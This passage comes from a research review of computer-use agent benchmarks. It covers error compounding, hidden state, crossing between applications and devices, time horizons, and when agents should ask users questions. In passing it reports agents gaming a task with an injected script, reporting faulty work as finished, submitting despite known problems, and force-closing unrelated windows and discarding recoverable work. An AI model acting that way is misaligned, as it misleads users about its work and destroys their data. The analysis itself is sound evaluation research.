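- Conflict disambiguation (39 tasks) covers stale, contradictory or distracting information, where the agent must work out which source has authority.

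A low score on a tagged task doesn't show that the tagged challenge caused the failure, because the agent may have failed before reaching it. A high score can also mislead. GPT-5.5 passed a task built on Chrome's dinosaur game by injecting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys, so its success doesn't show whether it can react to a moving screen itself.

The developers therefore examined runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3, and labeled each run separately for every challenge in the task. "Handled" means the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it, if necessary by a workaround that respected the task. "Blocked" means the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it. "Untested" means the agent never reached the challenge, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past it. In a task about job applicants, for example, MiniMax M3 identified the right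 applicants but delivered only one of the expected CV files, so its run counts as blocked on multi-item tracking.

They conclude that all three models are weakest at recovering and maintaining hidden state. The models struggle mainly with implicit state, long lists, conflicting sources, and information that changes during the work. This fits the reimbursement claim well. But the raw scores on the same tasks don't show the same ranking.

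| Challenge in the task | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | 52.9% | 52.4% | 24.9% |
| Many items to track | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% | 23.2% |
| Implicit state | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% | 24.4% |
| Conflicting sources | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Changes during the task | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% | 17.9% |
| Media editing | 30 | 44.0% | 47.0% | 22.3% |
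| Precise visual work | 45 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 19.8% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 15.0% |

The figures are partial scores. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both averaged about 49% on the whole benchmark, so tasks with many items or several sources were, if anything, slightly easier for them than the rest. Completion rates don't show a special weakness either, since Opus 4.7 completed 18.6% of the tasks with implicit state, compared with about 14% of all tasks.

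Part of the explanation may be that a task score averages over about 27 checkpoints, and a hidden employee number might affect only one or two of them. The tags also overlap with the type of work. Tasks with hidden state are often office work, which these models do comparatively well, while tasks with video or 3D models lower the scores in other rows. The labels are a better guide to what stopped an agent, if one accepts the developers' judgment about causes, but they don't establish that tasks with hidden state are the hardest in the benchmark.

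Newer models have since overtaken all three. Shen and colleagues reviewed runs from some of these, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and found that lost state was still among the most frequent errors, along with misplaced clicks, unsaved work, and trouble with pop-ups and slow loading. They don't give counts by model, so we can't tell from their review whether hidden state now accounts for a smaller share of failures.

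### One application against several

Tasks that span applications are usually longer, and agents fail longer tasks more often for reasons unrelated to carrying information between applications. *WindowsWorld*, published in April 2026, includes a comparison meant to separate the two effects.

Its 181 tasks use 17 ordinary Windows programs, and 77.9% of the tasks need at least two. A language model wrote the tasks to suit 16 occupations, such as accountant and software engineer. Automatic checks then removed near-duplicates and broken links, and four people rejected tasks that were ambiguous or impossible to grade objectively. Agents could work only through the visible interface.

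The tasks average about five intermediate checkpoints each. Another model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, judged from the record of each run whether the agent had met them. On a sample of 100 tasks, its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human graders (Cohen's kappa of 0.87 for checkpoints and 0.83 for final results, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Gemini 3 Flash, using both screenshots and the accessibility tree, performed best. It completed 20.4% of the tasks and met 50.3% of the intermediate checkpoints.

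| Level | Tasks | Fewest actions needed, on average | Step limit | Completed by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One application | 39 | 9.7 | 15 | 35.9% |
| Several applications in a fixed order | 80 | 18.1 | 25 | 17.5% |
| Several applications with conditions | 50 | 27.8 | 40 | 14.0% |
| Impossible tasks, which the agent should refuse | 12 | – | 20 | 16.7% |

Task length alone could explain the drop after the first row, since the multi-application tasks need two to three times as many actions. *WindowsWorld* therefore compares single-application and multi-application tasks of about the same length, 10.9 and 11.3 actions on average. The agent completed 46.2% of the single-application tasks and 14.3% of the multi-application tasks. The share of intermediate checkpoints it met fell from 65.7% to 35.1%.

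This is the most direct evidence here that crossing between applications is hard in itself. The step limits don't explain the gap, because the multi-application tasks allowed 25 steps and the others only 15. The comparison is small, though. The paper doesn't name the model or give the number of tasks, but the reported 46.15% is what 6 out of 13 or 12 out of 26 would give. Matching tasks by length also doesn't remove other differences, since a task with two programs may involve a less familiar program or a file that is awkward to open.

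Given only screenshots, Gemini 3 Pro first failed at the first or second checkpoint in about 62% of runs on feasible tasks with several applications, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in about 49%. The paper's case studies include trouble opening files with Chinese names and transferring information between applications. Failures this early in a task of 20 or 30 actions are hard to blame on a summary that dropped a detail hundreds of steps later. Agents can fail the first time they move information between applications, and better notes would do little to prevent that.

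The results for some other models probably reflect the set-up more than their ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed none of the 181 tasks when working from screenshots, although it had completed 42.9% of OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 15 steps. A model that capable should complete at least a few single-application tasks. The most likely cause of its score of zero is the click format, which was the same for all the general-purpose models and may not have suited this one.

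### Between a phone and a computer

Moving a fact between devices involves the same four stages, but the transfer is harder. Two programs on one computer share a clipboard and a file system, while a phone and a desktop may share neither, so the agent has to find a channel, send the fact through it and know where it arrived.

In JarvisGUI, the agent carried information between devices through a file server that it reached in a browser. To move a file from the phone to the computer, it had to open the server's address, log in, choose a folder and upload the file, then repeat most of these steps on the computer to download it. All of these actions counted toward a 50-step limit. At every step, the planner saw screenshots of an Android phone, a Windows computer and an Ubuntu computer and had to choose which device to act on. Some errors came from that choice alone, such as when a model failed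 to connect "C drive" with Windows.

Chen and colleagues also built 50 single-device workflows with dependencies, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of a second device. The best of their six systems completed 16% of these workflows. The best result was 8% on cross-device workflows without dependencies and 2% on those with dependencies. Systems finished 23% to 29% of the subtasks in the single-device workflows, about the same share as in cross-device workflows without dependencies. That share fell sharply only when a workflow had both dependencies and several devices.

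Much of this is because the test used small open models. The best one completed 42.4% of the single tasks that make up the workflows, so it would finish three unrelated ones in a row only about 8% of the time.

Shen and colleagues tested leading models on a benchmark of 300 tasks, with 48 for each of Windows, macOS, Ubuntu, iOS, Android and the web, plus 12 that pair a desktop with an Android phone. The handoff is easier in those 12 because the phone appears in a window on the desktop. The agent sees both devices in one screenshot, controls both with the mouse and keyboard, and can copy text between them through a shared clipboard.

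A typical workflow starts with a note on the phone, continues with a document on the desktop, and ends with calendar entries, tasks or a file on the phone. The evaluator inspects both devices and accepts the returned records only if they exactly match the expected ones, with no extras. An agent that tries to control the phone with developer commands fails the task.

Claude Opus 5.5 completed 10 of the 12 workflows, the same 83.3% as the human participants. GPT-6 Astra completed seven, Gemini 4 Argon six and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash four, and the two smallest models completed none. Each task is worth 8.3 percentage points, so the order of the leading models could easily change if another dozen tasks were added.

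Opus 5.5, the strongest model, did better on the paired tasks than on the six single platforms, where it averaged 66%, so the second device was not its main obstacle. Its worst result was 41.7% on iPhone tasks, which involve no handoff between devices. Shen and colleagues argue that tasks with several applications are harder than tasks with one, and 53 of their tasks use several. But they split their main results by platform, so those results don't show how much harder these tasks are.

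These results are compatible with the low completion rates on *OSWorld 2.0* because the OS-Omni tasks are much shorter. People took 201 seconds on average on OS-Omni's desktop and phone tasks, while the median *OSWorld 2.0* workflow takes about 1.6 hours. An agent may be able to copy a short list from a phone to a spreadsheet but still lose track of a receipt total when an expense claim requires many facts.

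## How errors add up over hundreds of steps

An agent can spoil an expense claim by losing a receipt total, and there are many other ways to spoil one that takes 493 steps. Even an agent that almost always chooses the right next step can fail most tasks of that length.

### The arithmetic of small errors

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$ regardless of the others, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The chance of success is then

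$$P = p^n.$$

With $p = 0.99$, the agent completes about 74% of 30-step tasks, which are roughly as long as a run on the original OSWorld. It completes about 4% of 318-step tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps on *OSWorld 2.0* when it took one action at a time.

To complete half of its 318-step tasks, an agent can make an error that ruins the task on no more than about one step in 460. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks in those runs, which implies about one such error every 160 steps.

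Most wrong steps don't ruin anything, of course. If a menu fails to open, the agent sees this in the next screenshot and clicks again. Let $r$ be the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs. A step now spoils the task only if the agent gets it wrong and also fails to repair it, so

$$P = \left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^n.$$

For an agent with $p = 0.99$, the chances of success are:

| Share of errors repaired | 30 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
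|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 37% | 4% |
| Half | 86% | 61% | 20% |
| Nine in ten | 97% | 90% | 73% |

The rate of making errors and the rate of failing to repair them count equally in the formula. An agent that repairs nine errors in ten does exactly as well as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none, so checking matters as much as accuracy. Checks add steps that can also go wrong, but they are still worthwhile. If checking doubled the run to 636 steps, an agent that repaired nine errors in ten would succeed 53% of the time, compared with 4% for the 318-step run without repair.

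An agent can't repair an error it doesn't see, though, and rereading its own work often won't reveal one. Suppose the agent handling the caterer's invoice misreads the €230 discount as €320, writes the wrong total in its notes and copies that total into the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet will match the notes, so the agent would have to check the original email to find the mistake. Checking also can't reverse a payment that has left the account. So $r$ is high for a missed click and much lower for a misread figure, and most of the errors that remain at the end of a run are like the misread figure.

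### How much effort agents put into repair

*OSWorld 2.0* divided runs by five models into five-step windows and labeled what the agent was doing in each. Working out what was on the screen accounted for 15.5% of the activity, reasoning about how a tool behaves for 13.8%, extracting information for 12.8% and verification for 9.8%. Recovery and repair together stayed below 7% for every model. For Opus 4.7, recovery was under 2% and repair about 3%, while for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each was close to 3%.

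An agent may spend a low share of its effort on repair because it makes few errors and fixes them quickly, or because it doesn't notice them. At an error rate of 1%, a 318-step run contains about three errors. If the agent needed five steps to notice and undo each one, repairing them all would take about 16 steps, or 5% of the run. An agent that never noticed its mistakes could have a similar share or a lower one, so we can't infer $r$ from the share alone.

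Individual runs are better evidence that agents are poor at correcting their errors. In the purchase-order task, the manager keeps posting in the team chat while the agent works. The new messages replace a rule the agent has already read, then change the spending limit and the permitted vendors. Once agents had built a decision into their plan, they often didn't go back and redo the work when later messages arrived. In other tasks, agents noticed a problem and submitted the result anyway. Agents also often report faulty work as finished.

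The developers expect "outsized gains" from better monitoring and self-repair. The formula supports that expectation, but their runs compare different models rather than the same model with and without a checking stage, so the size of the gain is still uncertain.

### Failures cluster by task

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and the *OSWorld 2.0* scores show that they aren't. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%, and a task has about 27 checkpoints. If each checkpoint independently had a 54.8% chance of passing, all 27 would pass in roughly one task in 11 million, but Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks.

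The scores were also more spread out than they would have been if the checkpoints were independent. A fifth of the tasks had full marks and the rest averaged about 43%, whereas with independent checkpoints nearly every task would have scored between 35% and 75%. Claude Fable 5.1's September scores have the same pattern. The model had a partial score of 77.9% and completed 41.7% of the tasks, but with independent checkpoints it would have completed about 0.1%.

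This is a crude test. Checkpoints carry different weights, so a partial score isn't exactly a pass rate, and the number of checkpoints varies between tasks. The 54.8% is an average over tasks as different as a visa form and a video edit. Checkpoints within a task also depend on each other, since an agent that never submits a claim fails every check on the submitted claim. Correcting for these problems would change the one in 11 million figure a great deal, but several of them also cause successes and failures to bunch together.

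Repeated runs of the same task give more direct evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, launches six runs of each task in its software tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

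Desktop work is similar. Wang and colleagues ran the model Kimi K2.6 up to six times on a subset of the tasks in DeskCraft, the benchmark of creative and engineering software. With one attempt, it solved 28.7% of the standard tasks, which have no user messages after the first. If every task had the same 28.7% chance on each attempt, at least one of six attempts would succeed on 87% of them. The actual figure was 45.6%, so the agent failed more than half of the tasks on all six attempts. The share that it solved on every attempt (pass^k) fell as the number of attempts grew.

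So whether an agent finishes a task depends a lot on which task it is. A version of the formula can allow for this. Let $t$ be the length of a task, measured by how long a person needs for it, and let $\lambda$ be the rate at which the agent makes unrepaired errors per minute of that time. The chance of success is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which is $p^n$ rewritten for a continuous length. Now let $\lambda$ vary between tasks, with low rates common and high ones rare. If it follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$, the average success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

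$$\int_0^\infty h e^{-h\lambda}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+t/h}.$$

Here $h$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For tasks ten times as long as $h$, the mixed formula gives a 9% success rate, compared with 0.1% if every task had the same error rate and $h$ were unchanged. The exponential distribution is only a convenient choice. Any spread of difficulty has the same kind of effect, because the long tasks that agents finish are the ones with low error rates.

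### Completion on longer tasks

Two annotators timed each *OSWorld 2.0* task to estimate how long a skilled person needs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. None of the models the developers plotted completed more than 10% of tasks between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

If a typical task in the shortest group takes 30 minutes and the score there is 22%, a single error rate predicts a score of about 0.05% on a task of two and a half hours. The mixed formula gives $h \approx 8.5$ minutes and predicts about 5%, which is compatible with the published results. It also predicts about 81% on a two-minute task. Leading agents score 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld, whose median task takes about two minutes.

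This agreement shouldn't carry much weight, because the two benchmarks use different software and grading, and the 30-minute task time for the first group is an assumption. The calculation is more useful for interpreting the zero. At 200 minutes, the mixed formula predicts a 4% success rate, or less than one expected success in a group of 20 tasks, so a result of zero doesn't show that the agents could never finish work of that length. The results are also for June's models, and the best completion rate has since doubled.

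DeskCraft sorts its 386 standard tasks by the kind of work they need instead of by how long they take. A first-level (L1) task is one clearly specified operation. An L2 task combines two to four operations that depend on each other. An L3 task comes from real professional workflows and has a larger goal, several connected subtasks and a set of files to work from.

| Level | Kimi K2.6: completed | Kimi K2.6: average steps | GPT-5.4: completed | GPT-5.4: average steps |
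|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | – | 30.8 | – | 25.0 |
| L2 | 41.0% | 48.8 | 40.7% | 44.3 |
| L3 | 21.6% | 77.7 | 9.5% | 71.2 |

These figures provide another check on the basic formula. If each agent had kept the per-step error rate implied by its L2 result, both would have completed about 24% of the L3 tasks. Kimi K2.6 came close, so the extra length could account for most of its decline. GPT-5.4 did far worse, which suggests the L3 tasks contained something it handled badly regardless of length. Wang and colleagues blame weak long-range planning and state management. However, the step averages include failed runs, which may take more or fewer steps than the tasks require.

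The first two levels don't fit the formula. If the three levels are roughly equal in size, as Wang and colleagues suggest by calling them balanced, the overall scores imply that Kimi K2.6 completed about 39% of L1 tasks, slightly less than its L2 rate, although its L1 runs were much shorter. Agents find the professional programs hard, and a single operation in an unfamiliar 3D program can be harder than four in a spreadsheet. One likely reason for the low L1 score is that some of these professional programs have more L1 tasks, while familiar applications have more L2 and L3 tasks.

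### Why longer step budgets add little

Wang and colleagues tested whether letting an agent run longer helps it finish more tasks. They gave Kimi K2.6 up to 300 steps per task. It had completed 17.0% of the tasks by step 25 and 34.3% by step 100. After that it finished only 13 more tasks, four of them after step 150 and none after step 200.

A larger step limit helps only the runs that would otherwise have been cut short, and many agents stop well before the limit because they treat the task as finished. GPT-5.5 had 500 steps per task in the main *OSWorld 2.0* runs and used 95 on average, so its completion rate was almost the same with a limit of 150 steps as with 500. In the compounding formula, extra steps raise the success rate only if the agent uses them to find and repair errors, since each step is also a chance to make a new one.

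A step limit can be too low, as the 15-step limit was on the original OSWorld. Opus 4.7 needed hundreds of steps for much of *OSWorld 2.0*, and a cap of 100 would have lowered its score considerably. Once the limit covers a typical run, raising it further improves scores very little.

A deeper problem with counting steps is that nobody knows the right unit. Batching more than doubled the number of actions Opus 4.8 took per task and nearly halved the number of steps, while its completion rate rose only from 18.5% to 20.6%. If each action carried its own risk of ruining the task, the completion rate should have fallen a lot, and if each step did, it should have risen a lot. The small change in completion rate suggests that most of the risk lies in a limited number of decisions, such as which message to believe or which receipt to attach, and that batching doesn't change those decisions.

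Longer reasoning has also had mixed results. GPT-5.5 produced about 37,000 output tokens per task and Opus 4.8 about 224,000. The developers conclude that extra computation mostly raises partial credit. Their figures don't quite support this, because the gap between the two models is larger in completion (13.0% to 20.6%) than in partial score (49.5% to 54.8%). The comparison is also between different models, so it is weak evidence of what either would gain from thinking longer.

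### Does human time predict what agents find hard?

METR has turned the link between length and success into a widely quoted measure. Under the method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, takes the geometric mean of their successful times, and fits a curve of the form

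$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. With $\beta = 1$ this is the mixed formula above. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time of the horizon at about 131 days for models released since 2023.

*OSWorld 2.0* argues that the time a task takes a person doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is for a computer-use agent. Of the tasks that took people under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents, meaning that five models averaged a partial score above 70%, and 44.4% were hard, meaning that the models averaged below 30%. The paper's explanation is that a short task can still require things agents do badly. For example, a person easily closes a moving pop-up, while an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be.

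The 11.1% is weaker evidence than it looks because it seems to be a single task out of nine. The published percentages fit a split of the 108 tasks into 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard ones. The bar for "easy" was also high, since no model at launch had an overall partial score above 55%. The rest of the comparison supports human time as a predictor. The share of tasks that agents found hard rose from 44.4% in the shortest group to 57.4% in the middle one and 76.3% in the longest.

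METR doesn't claim that its software results carry over to the desktop. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because of poor perception. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes on software tasks, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Dividing by 40 to 100 gives 3 to 7 minutes, not far from the 8.5 minutes that the *OSWorld 2.0* results imply for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The figures may be close by chance, because the ratio came from other tasks and METR's page lists no software horizon for either newer model.

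How long a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI, even within software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI systems and dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. That flat stretch covers most of the range that *OSWorld 2.0* counts as easy for people. METR's January note also reports that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance coding jobs and a model's success on them, although the price should roughly track the hours involved.

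Tasks of equal length also differ widely in difficulty, which matters most when an agent must be reliable. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, argues that this variation makes METR's 80% horizons roughly ten times too long, because hard tasks of a given length lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it.

The human times are also uncertain. METR measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3. The *OSWorld 2.0* estimates, which used two annotators per task, probably have similar problems.

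METR last updated its position on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models are still improving exponentially on tasks where a program can check the answer, but they are weaker on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful.

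Critics think that even this overstates progress on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the projections from a general index of model capability, which may explain part of the gap, but the direction of the gap matches METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

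For computer use, then, the time a task takes a human predicts an agent's average success rate on one kind of work fairly well, but it is a poor guide to any particular task. An agent that finishes an hour of form-filling can fail a ten-minute job with a moving pop-up. Time horizons also don't measure how well an agent handles exchanges with the user, the other difficulty in many office tasks. METR's January note points out that none of its tasks involves several turns with a person, so a long horizon doesn't show whether the agent could do the work alone or would need the feedback that an employee gets from a manager.

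## Asking, interrupting and correcting during a task

Some tests now let computer-use agents ask the user for missing details, and let the user step in when the work is going wrong. DeskCraft, for example, has an ASK action. Agents rarely ask for the details they need, and when the instructions change partway through a task, they often leave work in place that no longer fits.

### When a question is worth the interruption

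A question always costs the user a little time. A guess costs nothing if it is right and a lot if it is wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, $C$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask when

$$pC > c.$$

Suppose an agent is 80% sure which of two templates a manager wants for a report, and using the wrong one would mean an hour of rework. Guessing would lead to an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes of rework, while a question would take the manager two minutes to read and answer. With these times, the agent should guess only if it is at least about 97% sure, the point at which the average rework from guessing falls to two minutes.

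Eric Horvitz of Microsoft applied this reasoning to software in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz proposed that the program estimate how likely it is that the user has a certain goal, then act, ask or do nothing, whichever has the highest expected utility.

Some mistakes are much harder to fix than others, even within a single task. If the agent charges the caterer's invoice to the wrong budget, the manager changes one cell. If it pays €1,840 instead of €1,610, someone has to get the extra money back. The agent should therefore ask about the payment even when it is fairly sure, but it may not need to ask about the budget. It can also make mistakes easier to fix, by preparing the payment as a draft and asking just before sending it, or by picking the likelier budget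 and telling the manager that it did.

Several small doubts can together justify a question when none of them would alone. Suppose a form has ten details, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and each error takes ten minutes to fix. Guessing one detail loses half a minute on average, so a two-minute question about it takes longer than it saves. Guessing all ten loses five minutes on average, so one message listing the ten assumptions saves time if the manager can check it in less than five minutes.

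The rule can fail because the agent has to estimate $p$. An agent that is 98% sure but right only 80% of the time will compare 1.2 minutes of expected rework with a two-minute question and carry on without asking. Its actual expected rework is 12 minutes, so it should have asked.

### What agents do when a detail is missing

DeskCraft (Wang et al., June 2026) groups its interactive tasks by the kind of exchange they involve and compares the success of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 on each kind. Both models did best when the user corrected a finished result, worse when the user interrupted the work, and worst when they had to ask for something, which they rarely did. Most of these failures seem to come from committing too early to a first guess.

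The agents had good reason to ask questions. Kimi's harness gave it a tool for asking them and told it to use the tool whenever the request was ambiguous or lacked details. Asking also carried no penalty, since DeskCraft scores only the final state of the desktop. By the rule above, an agent should ask at the slightest doubt to score well on DeskCraft.

Some of the difference between kinds of task could come from the applications involved. GPT-5.4 completed none of the interactive tasks in seven of the 13 application groups, and if the clarification tasks fall mostly in those groups, their low scores are weaker evidence that agents struggle to ask questions. The overall scores don't suggest that talking to a user is a great handicap in itself. GPT-5.4 completed 27.6% of the interactive tasks and 31.6% of the standard ones, but the interactive tasks all come from the two harder levels. It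 would have scored about 25% on an equal mix of standard tasks from those levels. Kimi K2.6, however, did worse on interactive tasks, completing 25.7% of them against about 31% for the same mix of standard tasks.

Task 024 in *OSWorld 2.0* shows how failing to ask the user a question can get an application rejected. A student asks the agent to fill in an application for the DS-2019, a form needed for a J-1 student visa, and to make sure there are no problems before submitting it. A certificate of deposit among the documents on the desktop shows $12,000, but the program costs $18,000, and the portal warns that it will reject applications without enough financial evidence. Nothing on the computer accounts for the other $6,000, so the agent has to ask the student about it.

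Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 filled in all nine questionnaires, stopped before the signature at step 283, and sent the student a message with the work done so far, the size of the shortfall and the portal's warning. This is close to what the rule recommends, because the chance that submitting would go wrong was near 100%, and a rejected visa application would hurt the student far more than spending a minute reading the message. The timing was also reasonable, because none of the questionnaires depended on the answer. If the student had needed a week to get a new certificate, asking earlier would have been better.

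Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each completed one of the benchmark's six tasks that call for a question like this, while Qwen 3.7-Plus and MiniMax M3 completed none. The developers say Opus 4.7 is better at judging when to ask, since its partial score on these tasks was 52.0% and GPT-5.5's was 43.1%. That gap is about half the credit for one task, so the single visa run is nearly as informative as the average.

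Agents also go ahead without asking when the instruction is clear but an action could destroy something. In Task 092, the user wants a spinning 3D logo in a presentation. When LibreOffice became unstable, GPT-5.5 shut it down several times with a command that closes every LibreOffice window, including any unrelated to the task. LibreOffice then offered to recover the open document, but the agent clicked "Discard" and confirmed the choice. The chance of losing unsaved work may have been small, but nobody could have restored it, and the user could have answered a question in a few seconds.

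### How much asking helps

To measure how much an agent's questions help, a test has to control how much the instruction leaves out. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, February 2026) does this for phone agents with 240 tasks for 25 Android apps. Each task starts from a full list of what the user wants, and the instruction leaves out parts of that list. In one example, the user wants a fish burger meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice.

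| Clarity level | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | The full order and the menu path to follow | Carry out the steps |
| Standard | The full order | Plan the steps |
| Incomplete | The name of the meal | Find out about the drink and the ice |
| Ambiguous | A request for "a hamburger meal" | Find out which meal |

AutoGLM, an agent that can't ask questions, completed 65.2% of the detailed tasks and none of the ambiguous ones. Fairy, which can ask questions, was less accurate at carrying out explicit steps but completed 26.2% of the ambiguous tasks. When Sun and colleagues turned off questions and reran the ambiguous tasks that Fairy had solved, it completed none of them and met 23.8% of the user's requirements.

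This shows that Fairy's questions mattered, but it exaggerates how much they would matter in daily life. To stop agents from succeeding by luck, Sun and colleagues set every missing detail to something other than the app's default. For example, if the app preselects Coke, the user wants Coke Zero. A guess is then almost sure to fail, so $p$ is close to 1. Real users often want the default, so an agent that accepted it without asking would often be right. The rerun also covered only tasks that had succeeded once, and some of those might have failed a second time even with questions allowed.

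These systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, which are weak by late-2026 standards. Four months later, DeskCraft found that stronger models also tended not to ask, so low ability probably isn't the only cause.

### Why interruptions are harder than corrections

A correction usually comes after the agent has finished. The user has seen the result and says what to change, for example that the title should be blue. The agent can open the file, make the change and check it without knowing how it produced the rest.

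An interruption comes when the agent has carried out only part of its plan. The agent has to work out where it is, decide which finished parts relied on the old instruction, undo those, keep the others and replan the rest. In the dependency graph that JarvisGUI uses for workflows, a new instruction changes one node, and everything downstream of that node may now be wrong. If the manager moves the caterer's bill to another budget, nothing else changes, but if the manager changes the amount, the agent must also recheck whether the payment needs a second signature. Wang and colleagues similarly interpret their results as showing that agents are better at bounded local edits than at repairing a disrupted plan.

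Some actions are also harder to undo than to do. An agent can clear a cell it filled in, but it can't unsend an email, or withdraw a form if the portal has no button for that. The later the user interrupts, the more of these actions the agent has already taken.

In Task 035 of *OSWorld 2.0*, a purchase-order task, the agent has to decide which teams' requests to approve. The manager's rules in the team chat set budgets, vendors and dates, with some named exceptions.

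While the agent is reading a direct message about one request, a notification from Sarah, who posts the approvals, appears in the corner of the screen. She has spoken to the vice president and is reversing an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team, which changes one line of the form. Later she writes to correct two errors in her approvals. The spending cap for hardware is $2,000, not $1,000, and the approved hardware vendor is now CenTech Solutions.

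This correction affects every hardware request the agent has already judged, including the ones it turned down. Four invented requests show the effect, assuming that the cap applies to each item:

| Invented request | Under the old rules | Under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| $800 monitor from the old vendor | Approve | Reject, wrong vendor |
| $800 monitor from CenTech | Reject, wrong vendor | Approve |
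| $1,600 laptop from CenTech | Reject, wrong vendor and too expensive | Approve |
| $1,600 laptop from the old vendor | Reject, too expensive | Reject, wrong vendor |

Three of the four decisions change. An agent that rereads the rows it has approved will notice that the first monitor should now be rejected, but it will miss the two requests it should now approve, because they aren't on the form. To find them, it has to go back to the original requests or have kept a list of what it rejected and why. A single missed message can leave some wrong rows on the form and some correct ones off it.

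MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the later corrections, but it missed the same late approval that Opus 4.7 missed. It also added a log of the rejected requests to the workbook, which nobody had asked for.

Task 035 is harder than an interruption in DeskCraft in one respect. DeskCraft's harness puts the user's new message in front of the model and marks it as urgent. In Task 035, the news comes from a third party, and the agent has to notice a small pop-up or think to reread the channel before it can revise anything. An agent that fails may have missed the message, in which case a habit of checking the channel before submitting could help. Or it may have read the message and not gone back over its work, in which case a record of reasons could help.

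Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed three of the ten tasks that change while the agent works, about twice their usual rate. One of GPT-5.5's three is probably the dinosaur game that it beat with a script, and ten tasks are too few to tell how hard this kind of task is compared with others. Still, agents can cope with some changes during a task, but they fail when a change affects many earlier decisions.

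### Requirements that arrive in pieces

Language models had the same trouble in text-only conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits existing test questions into pieces that a simulated user reveals one message at a time. In one question, Jay needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the hourly rate, the target and finally the melting rate.

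A model that answers as soon as it can will divide 60 snowballs by 20 an hour and give three hours. When the user mentions the melting, the model has to discard that answer and calculate that Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so he needs five hours. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to build on the earlier answer instead.

The experiment covered more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. Average performance fell from 90% when models received the full question at once to 65% when they received it in pieces. The paper also reports a 39% drop, presumably an average of the relative losses on each task. The drop appeared in every model and even in conversations of only two turns. Models that received the question in pieces did worse even though they had several attempts, with the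 conversation stopping as soon as they gave a correct answer, while models that received the full question had only one.

Most of the loss was in reliability. In their best conversations, models did nearly as well as with the full question, but the gap between their best and worst conversations on the same question widened greatly. Laban and colleagues attribute this to long answers, solutions offered too early, details invented to fill gaps, and too much reliance on previous attempts. DeskCraft's agents similarly commit to a guess too early, and they have usually built on it by the time the missing detail arrives.

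### Whether 2026 models still get lost

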